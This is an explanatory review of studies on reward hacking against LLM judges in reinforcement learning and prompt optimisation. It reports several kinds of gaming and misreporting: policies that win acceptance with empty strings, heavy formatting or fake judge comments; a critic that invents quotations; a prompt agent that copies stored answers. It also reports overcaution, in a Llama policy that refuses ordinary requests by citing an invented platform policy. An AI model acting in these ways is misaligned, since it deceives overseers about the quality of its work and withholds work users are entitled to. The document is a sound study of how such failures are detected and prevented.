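If the judge accepts one of the eight answers, *q* is 1/8 and that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, *q* is 3/4 and each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54. (The first figure is slightly below the +2.6 in that example because this formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.) At the start of training, the exploitable judges accepted 19 to 23% of answers to hard questions and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones. On average, an accepted shortcut therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard questions as on easy ones.

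The other reason is that shortcuts compete with correct answers. A shortcut that the judge accepts 61% of the time earns far more reward than the average answer to a hard question, but no more than the average answer to an easy one, which the policy usually answers correctly. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for the judge's average acceptance rate, the AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the adjusted score no longer flagged frequent shortcuts on easy questions.

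Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, since the two groups of questions also came from different mixtures of sources. If it is, developers have a problem, because a model has most to learn from the questions it usually fails.

### How far the result carries

The study used one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 patterns that other researchers had already found. Its main limitation is that the patterns were planted. Before planting, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all, and the controls showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which of several available shortcuts a policy adopts, but not how often it would find one that had not been planted.

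The 7-billion-parameter policies trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues found the shortcuts unaided. Luck seems to matter too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that repeated the same training on MATH problems ten times with different random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. If the policy produces a shortcut very rarely, a few early samples may determine whether training ever reinforces it.

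A policy may also find a flaw that isn't on any list of known flaws. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use digital tools, reports an example from outside mathematics. Its checker compares an agent's actions with reference actions and uses an LLM judge for parts that can't be matched exactly. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill the text of its actions with increasingly complex code, which the judge accepted. Adding a style check stopped this.

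Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied instruction following and medical questions. A second judge added a bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a special format. Although the bonus was always the same size, the policy took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit it in six of the eight settings and never did in the other two. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely in those two, which fits the role of frequency in exposure. But the policy also found a feature sooner if answers with that feature tended to be good, which exposure does not account for. Ordinary training can make such a feature more common before the policy exploits it.

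Some newer judges still have these flaws. Lyu and colleagues found that, of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5%. Developers can't infer a judge's weaknesses from its age or family, but testing 14 strings on a few hundred problems takes little compute compared with a failed training run.

### When formatting passed for a correct answer

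While comparing combinations of rewards, Su (2026) accidentally found a shortcut that is harder to notice than empty answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* describes 16 training runs, covering four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the reference answers.

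Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the model's score on SimpleQA rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that was not used in training, but GPT-4o graded it too. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs, including those that trained other models on the same questions with the same judge.

Su checked the result on a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, well below the peak in the training curves. But only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer or its main words, compared with 8.0% before training. Of the answers GPT-4o marked correct, 85% did not contain the reference. Five repeated gradings gave between 32% and 34%, so random variation in the judge does not explain the gap.

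The style of the answers had changed. They were now much longer, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 55% of the answers included a "Key context" section with invented content, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o add structure to other models' answers without changing their content, and then grade them again. On SimpleQA, the untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, or to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. This is good evidence that the judge rewarded presentation, but it doesn't prove that formatting was the only cause. The models that rewrote the answers may have added some correct facts, and the context that the trained policy invented was new content as well as formatting.

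A standard test for formatting bias might have missed the problem. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. Four judges strongly preferred the formatted version. The fifth, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral and chose it about as often as human readers did. But Soumik's judges compared two answers, while Su's judge graded one answer at a time against a reference. Su's policy also had hundreds of steps to find the particular style that worked on its judge.

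Su's original judge used a long prompt with worked examples and detailed rules for unusual cases. Su replaced that prompt with a five-line one for checking whether the answer means the same as the reference, and removed the randomness from the judge's replies. The problem has not recurred in many later runs. Su made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped. The later runs may also have avoided the problem by chance, since only one of the original 16 runs had gone wrong.

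## Judges without an answer key reward convincing mistakes

The judges that accepted empty or heavily formatted answers could compare them with the correct answer. Many tasks have no answer key, and a reference-free judge gets only the question and the policy's solution. To find out what policies learn from such judges, researchers use problems with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and use them separately to check whether the policy's solutions are correct.

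Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. They were then trained with GRPO for at least 150 steps, generating eight answers to each of eight problems per step. A judge with fixed parameters read every solution and had to answer "yes" or "no", without reasoning first, when asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward, between 0 and 1, rose with the judge's preference for "yes" over "no".

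Wang used 12 combinations of the two policies with eight judges, which came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. As a control, Wang trained the policies with the same recipe but gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Approval rises while accuracy doesn't

The table shows results on the held-out problems for the three Qwen2.5 judges and the control, before training and after 150 steps. An answer counts as accepted if its score exceeds a threshold, which Wang set before training so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

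| Source of the reward | Policy | Share accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| 3B judge | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 3B judge | 1.5B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| 7B judge | 0.5B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| True answer | 0.5B | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |
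| True answer | 1.5B | – | 0.61 → 0.65 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. Across all 12 combinations, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points, which is about the size of the sampling error. The weakest judge in the table ended up approving nearly all of the smaller policy's answers, though only 9% were correct.

In the control, training on true answers raised the bigger policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096) on a larger set of 500 held-out problems. The same recipe could therefore teach this policy something, but it did not when the judges supplied the rewards. The smaller policy gained 0.022 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059), so it may have learned nothing from either kind of reward in so short a run. Its collapse under the 1.5B judge can still be attributed to that judge's rewards, since true rewards left its accuracy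 almost unchanged.

Even a developer who tracked accuracy during training could have missed the problem, because the answers the policies wrote in training did become more accurate. For the smaller policy under the 7B judge, the share of correct answers rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. But in training the policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities, whereas the held-out test always took the most likely word. After 50 steps under the 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random picking. With the most likely words, it had risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the apparent progress came from the policy producing its most likely answers more consistently. The control runs showed the same effect, so it comes from this training recipe and not from the policy fooling the judge.

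### What a convincing mistake looks like

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The task is to find the total. At step 57, the larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1.

This case was typical. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that an automatic check had marked wrong, 127 followed a wrong plan, such as leaving out a step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity in the problem. A few were actually correct. The wrong ones were fluent, confident solutions, unlike the strings without content that fool judges with an answer key. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average than the ones that didn't, so they were not padded.

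Before training, the judges already accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers, and wrong answers were common, so the policies did not need to find a rare shortcut by chance. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, exposure was high from the first step.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern in a larger model that judged its own work. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each GSM8K problem, judged them without a key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of accepted answers had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a format that left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason normally and solved 84% of a related set of problems, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. A judge can wrongly accept only wrong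 answers, so acceptance can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. The gap can therefore grow largest when a policy works on problems at the limit of its ability.

According to Zhou, judges reward convincing mistakes because a judge that sees a finished solution rates how plausible it looks. When the judge was told to recompute the answer and reject the solution if unsure, its false-positive rate was still 72%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the solution and accepted only matching answers. When used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

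The remedy requires a judge that can solve the task and an answer short enough to compare with the judge's own. The judge in this experiment solved 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became easier to exploit when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also doesn't help with essays or advice, where two good answers can differ completely.

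### How the verdict loses information

When the smaller policy trained against the 7B judge, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.161 to 0.47. Such a rise reduces the mutual information between the judge's verdict and the answer's correctness. The following illustrative calculation assumes that half of the answers are correct and that the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones throughout.

With half of the answers correct, the information in a verdict is

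I = H((TPR + FPR)/2) − (H(TPR) + H(FPR))/2

where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p.

- **Before training:** the judge accepts (0.80 + 0.161)/2 = 48% of all answers. The information is 0.999 − (0.722 + 0.637)/2 = 0.32 bits.
- **After training:** it accepts (0.80 + 0.47)/2 = 63.5%. The information is 0.947 − (0.722 + 0.997)/2 = 0.09 bits.

Each verdict thus carries little more than a quarter of the information it had at the start, because more of the wrong answers are now of the kind that this judge can't recognise as wrong. The judge itself hasn't changed, but its accuracy measured before training will soon no longer apply to the answers the policy produces.

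The final figure depends somewhat on the assumed true-positive rate. Wang fixed this rate at 0.80 only at the start, and it may well have risen along with overall acceptance. If the judge came to accept 90% of correct answers, the final figure would be 0.17 bits. The assumption hardly matters for the 1.5B judge, because its false-positive rate with the smaller policy reached 0.99. Even if it accepted every correct answer, a verdict would carry about 0.005 bits.

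A stricter threshold would let fewer wrong answers through, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that it also teaches models to refuse questions they could answer.

### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what determines the damage from rewarding convincing mistakes. Some think it depends on the judge's capability relative to the policy's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Others think it depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever policy it faces. If the first view is right, a judge that is good enough today will fail once the policy becomes more capable than it, so developers will have to keep improving the two together.

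Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, supply a theory for the relative view. They treat oversight as a game and give both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. An overseer with rating E_G succeeds against an opponent with rating E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. But these ratings are for one particular game, and the effect of general capability on them varies between games. When language models played a judge and two debaters, greater capability helped the judge but not the debaters. When they hid or looked for malicious code, capability helped the side hiding it more than the side looking for it. So even in this theory, the same difference in general capability can lead to very different results in different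 games.

The two views are hard to tell apart by experiment. With a single policy, a more accurate judge also has a larger lead over the policy, so both views predict less damage. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy fooled it sooner. But these changes made the judge both less accurate and less capable than the policy, so the result fits either view.

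Wang therefore compared pairs of combinations in which the judge with the larger lead over its policy was the less accurate one. In the first pair, the 3B judge was about six times the size of its 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge was about five times the size of its 1.5B policy. The 3B judge also had the larger lead in skill. If the lead were decisive, the false-positive rate should have risen no faster with the 3B judge. Instead, it rose halfway from its initial value to 100% after about 26 steps with the 3B judge, compared with 90 with the 7B judge. In the second pair, the less accurate judge also reached the halfway point sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37.

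How far the exploitation went also points to the judge. Wang measures its depth as

depth = (FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

averaged over steps 101 to 150. A depth of 0 means that the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. Over the 12 combinations, the correlation between the judge's initial AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, so policies exploited accurate judges less deeply. The correlation between depth and the judge's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Tripling the size of the policy did not make matters worse under the 3B judge, where depth was 0.82 for the smaller policy and 0.65 for the larger. Under the 7B judge it was 0.37 for both, after a correction for answers that the automatic check had misread.

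Still, 12 combinations can't formally separate the two explanations. Wang calculates the lead from the judge's AUC and the policy's initial accuracy, so lead and AUC rank judges of the same policy identically, and only the contrast between two policies can distinguish them. The interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. Neither AUC nor lead clearly correlated with speed.

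The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. The only judge smaller than its policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but it also fooled a judge of its own size almost completely, so the experiment could not show whether smaller judges are fooled more.

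AUC doesn't fully predict how exploitable a judge is either. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters facing the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, though their initial AUCs differed much less, at 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83. The fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues was more accurate than the original but easier to exploit. This result probably differs from Wang's because the two involve different kinds of answer. An AUC calculated on a policy's ordinary answers measures how well the judge recognises ordinary mistakes, which are what Wang's policies exploited. It doesn't measure how the judge reacts to a lone bracket, which hardly ever appears among ordinary answers.

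### Judges that reason before they score

All of Wang's judges answered without first writing out their reasoning. A judge that does so has a better chance of noticing that 5 + 8 + 28 isn't 31. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges are also better for training models on general instructions, which have no answer key. It uses a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge instead.

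The gold judge rated about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce these ratings. The judges without reasoning had up to 14 billion parameters and learned to give the rating directly. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

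Every policy trained by a judge without reasoning ended up severely reward hacking. Its own judge rated it close to 9, while the gold judge's ratings rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. For policies trained by the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's ratings kept rising, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. The model had learned to refuse. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer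 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy, but the change did not work.

The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which scores the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing a model's answers with those of a reference model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained by a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. In its answers, it added requirements that its own text met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two Qwen policies trained by reasoning judges scored lower on the benchmark.

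The gold judge rated the policies trained with reasoning judges far higher, but its ratings of the Llama policy were worthless. The gold judge was also a language model, so answers that misled the training judge could mislead it too. The experiment would have looked like a success if no person had read the answers.

Further tests suggest why reasoning judges seemed to do so well. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without having them imitate the gold judge's reasoning, policies trained by those judges showed the usual decline. Judges that imitated only short reasoning produced policies with lower gold ratings than judges that imitated long reasoning. A 14B judge without reasoning that was given the gold judge's written criteria agreed with its ratings slightly more than the 8B reasoning judge did, but policies trained by the 14B judge still collapsed. Liu and colleagues conclude that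 access to the reasoning is essential. One explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also learns its errors, so both overrate the same answers.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite in creative writing. Its reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to the same gold judge. With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the policy trained by the direct judge peaked at 961 Elo points. The one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause.

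The gold judge in this study gave its verdicts without reasoning, so in both experiments the judges that did best were those that worked most like the gold judge. This makes it doubtful that either experiment measured better writing. A follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different gold judge was inconclusive. But they also found that direct judges kept improving a 4B policy as the judges grew beyond 4 billion parameters, which bears on the dispute about lead because it shows that a judge the same size as the policy is not enough.

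Evidence from problems with true answers is more favourable to judges that reason. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy took longer to fool a judge that could reason than one that couldn't, but it fooled both.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose showing the judge an argument against every answer. In debate training, one model plays two roles. As the generator it solves a problem, and as the critic it argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times. If a share *r* of the votes goes to the generator, the generator's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The model is trained in both roles, while the judge stays fixed. After training, the critic is dropped and only the generator's first answer matters.

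The experiment trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so this experiment covers the case of a model stronger than its judge, which Wang's mostly leaves out.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
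|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with critic | 0.747 |
| True answers | 0.773 |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between judge-based and true rewards: (0.747 − 0.726) / (0.773 − 0.726). This gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues attach more weight to what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, whereas adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when the peak has passed, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

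The policy trained by the judge alone had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Such tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills did. With true rewards, the policy did much better on training problems than on new ones, but with a judge the difference was small. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are the same whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

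*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its data fit that idea. In the experiment with the weakened judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. Critics that didn't learn during training were no improvement on the judge alone.

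Part of debate training's stability may reflect slower learning, because it used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the generator. The comparison rests on only three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference in peak accuracy by treating several answers to the same problem as independent.

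The critic also exploits the judge. With no limit on the length of its comments, it won almost every debate through verbosity, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but cut short any explanation of a subtle error. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations from the generator's solution. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic's proper role to that of a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Its lies would be tolerable as long as they push the generator towards correct solutions. In mathematics, a correct solution can usually withstand a false accusation. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tried the method on tasks with no objectively right answer, where a judge would find it harder to tell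 a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

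## Prompt optimisation in production: eleven ways the score misled

A judge's mistakes can also end up in a prompt when an optimiser rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes running such loops in production for several months, on commercial contracts, legal compliance and code quality. Wahi counts eleven ways the score misled the optimiser, although the list has twelve entries.

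Wahi ran two kinds of loop. One improves the prompt of an agent that does the work, such as finding contract clauses that break a policy. The agent works through a set of cases, an evaluator scores the answers, and the optimiser edits the prompt based on the failures. On the compliance tasks, software checks whether the agent classified the clause correctly and quoted the right passage, and an LLM judge compares its explanation with a human reviewer's. On the free-form contract tasks, a judge decides whether each answer meets a written requirement.

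In the other loop, the optimiser rewrites the prompt of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5, to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference ratings. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the two sets of ratings.

### Deleting the rubric improved the score

In an early version of the second loop, the judge's ratings were off by an average of 0.96 points. The optimiser then proposed a prompt in which a short placeholder replaced the entire scoring rubric, and this happened:

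1. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose that contained none of the rating fields the software expected.
2. The software could not read any ratings from this text. It did not report an error, but entered a default rating of 3 for every quality.
3. The average error fell to 0.92, because the original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings.
4. The loop selected the prompt without a rubric as the best version. A person discovered the mistake during an audit.

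A constant rating can have a lower mean absolute error than a judge's ratings. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's mean absolute error is 1.25. Rating every program 3 gives an error of only 0.5, but it cannot show which program is better. Mean absolute error, like calibration, therefore does not measure whether a judge can tell better programs from worse ones.

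### Faulty judges, faulty software and faulty labels

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes.

| Class | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judge | Overrates tidy code with serious defects; ranks trivial defects above serious ones; rejects correct explanations that use different words; commits to a score before reasoning |
| Software and metrics | Replaces unreadable ratings with 3s; crashes on correct answers in an unexpected format; rejects correct quotations that are shorter than the reference |
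| Reference labels | Mark violations as compliant; demand an answer that no sensible analysis would give |
| Reward hacking | The agent copies stored answers; the optimiser copies the judge's vocabulary; the judge's prompt fits only the cases used to tune it |

The deleted rubric was a software failure. Wahi describes a failure of the judge itself, involving a service that repeatedly reserved memory and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. In another program, some code silently discarded every error, and the judge called it defensive. The judge had found the relevant code but misjudged its effect, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

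The worst label failure began in the software that turned reviewers' feedback into reference labels. It looked for a particular piece of text in each record and, if that was missing, labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract without mandatory tax clauses therefore counted as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

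The clearest case of reward hacking involved the judge that compared explanations. The optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, even though the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Some of the earlier failures may have been undeserved, since Wahi also found that this kind of judge rejected correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase.

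In a different kind of reward hacking, an agent passed all 47 cases in a contract suite by copying the expected answers from the results of earlier runs, which were stored in its working folder. The coding agents that looked up recorded fixes did much the same. After Wahi deleted the stored results and removed the agent's file tools, it passed 68.1% of the cases. On five other suites, pass rates fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. Removing the tools may explain a little of the drop, because some prompts told the agent to read reference files, and four cases timed out when it couldn't.

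Of the four failures that distorted the score most, only the stuffed vocabulary depended on a weakness in an LLM's judgement. A perfect judge would not have prevented the deleted rubric from winning, the tax rules from disappearing or the agent from copying answers. So the report's evidence against LLM judges is narrower than its title suggests, and much of it concerns ordinary software and data. Developers can repair such faults once they have been found, as they can bugs in tests, but Wahi had much less success correcting the judge.

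### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi tested six versions of the code judge's prompt on 54 software repositories. The table shows how often the judge's rating matched the reference rating exactly.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limit on scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
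| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limit on scores for code that leaves event subscriptions open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed what the judge was told to value, and none raised agreement. Round 6 left the rubric unchanged but required the judge to write its reasons before its score. When the score comes first, the judge picks a number and then justifies it. Wahi concludes that constraints work better than advice, because a judge can ignore a sentence in a rubric but not a fixed order of output.

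This explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are small. Agreement rose from 23 repositories in round 5 to 28 in round 6, only three more than with the original prompt, and Wahi ran each version once. The drop in average error is somewhat stronger evidence because it reflects the size of every mistake.

The final prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. But senior engineers rated only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned on their ratings labelled the rest. If the engineers' 15 were also the tuning set, as the report's description suggests, part of the gap could come from the switch from engineers' ratings to the model's labels.

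### Checks that overrule a language model

Wahi responded by keeping LLM judges but taking away their final authority. The resulting system, PROCTOR, divides the loop among four roles. A Critic diagnoses why cases failed, an Optimizer drafts a small change to the prompt (a patch), and a Teacher reviews the text of the patch. All three are language models with no access to files or tools. An Orchestrator runs the cases and is the only component that can change the prompt.

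If S is the current prompt and p a patch, the system keeps the patch only if

M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M stands for the mechanical checks, T for the Teacher's approval and R for the pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks come first, and a patch that fails them is rejected even if the Teacher would approve it. They reject any patch that adds more than one example or tells the agent to read files or run commands, and they usually reject patches with more than two edits. They also confirm that software can still read the prompt and that the required output format is unchanged.

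*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical follow-up, points out that limiting edits does not limit their effect. One line can change an agent's behaviour completely, and many small patches can add up to a large change. The paper illustrates this with a calculation for a system with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. In one version, the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. An optimiser that can shift the system's behaviour only within limits then raises true quality to 0.60, while picking the highest-scoring of thousands of outputs lowers it to about 0.10. In the other version, the scorer overrates a worthless output that is already common, and the limited optimiser lowers true quality to 0.04. Restricting an optimiser can therefore protect against scoring errors on rare outputs, but not on common ones.

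PROCTOR also sets aside a frozen holdout, cases that the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher never see. The Orchestrator records only the overall pass rate on these cases and warns if the training score rises while the holdout score does not. In the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of general improvement, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is only two more passes. The seven compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, too few for a holdout.

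Even a large holdout would have missed some of the failures. New cases can show that a prompt has memorised old ones, but if the same judge scores them, a shortcut that works on every case will raise the scores on old and new cases alike. The stuffed vocabulary would have passed this test. It would also have met the condition on R, because the judge's verdicts determine the pass rate. For such shortcuts, the follow-up paper recommends a second evaluator as well as new cases.

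The last safeguard is the canary, a case that no honest agent can pass. Wahi got the idea from an error in the 47-case contract suite. One reference answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and the agent that copied stored answers reported it. PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. A canary can reveal copying even when nobody foresaw the method, but an agent that copies only some of the answers could avoid detection.

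### What the checks caught

Over about 50 rounds of optimisation on the ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

- **Six patches lowered the pass rate.** They had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved them. One reduced a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reversed all six after running the cases again.
- **Three patches told the agent to read files or run commands.**
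- **Two patches added too many examples.** The Optimizer's own instructions allowed three examples per patch, but the mechanical check allowed only one, so these rejections resulted from inconsistent settings.
- **One prompt had a placeholder instead of a rubric.** This is the incident described above, which a person discovered.
- **One agent passed a canary** by copying stored answers.

Running the cases again therefore stopped more bad patches than any other check. It also uses by far the most tokens. In one run on the 100-case suite, the evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while the three language-model roles used about 15,000.

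The six reversals also show that a favourable review of a patch proves little. The Teacher reads the proposed text but cannot observe its effect, and it may have the same weaknesses as any other judge. When it rejects a patch, the Optimizer receives its objections and can try up to three times, so a later draft may be better or may only satisfy the Teacher. Wahi found no mechanical remedy for judges that rank trivial defects above serious ones or reject correct explanations because they are worded differently.

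The report has one author, and the suites contain 9 to 100 cases. All the models belong to one family, most results come from single runs, and the systems are private, so nobody else can repeat the work. Wahi found the failures while pursuing other goals, so their number doesn't show how common each kind is. The report also doesn't compare loops with and without the safeguards. It is good evidence that these failures happen in real systems, but much weaker evidence that PROCTOR prevents them.

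### Finding a shortcut by reading the prompt

Researchers can read an optimised prompt, delete any passage that looks like a shortcut and measure how the score changes. Yang and Li (2026) do this in *Compile as Hypothesis* for a financial analysis task scored by a rule-based program. Their optimiser, GEPA, uses a language model that reviews failed cases and rewrites the prompt. It raised GPT-6's score on unseen cases from 0.704 to 0.844. The new prompt contained a section of style rules that reproduced parts of the scoring program. GEPA had inferred these rules from the score for each part of the answer. Deleting the section lowered the score to 0.809.

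Yang and Li therefore attribute about 0.035 of the gain to gaming and 0.105 to better instructions. This division is debatable, because deleting the section lowered only the measured accuracy, not the format score. Some of the style rules may have been useful. The experiment does show that an optimiser can reconstruct a program's scoring rules from side information, so prompts can adapt to an evaluator even when no LLM judges the answers.

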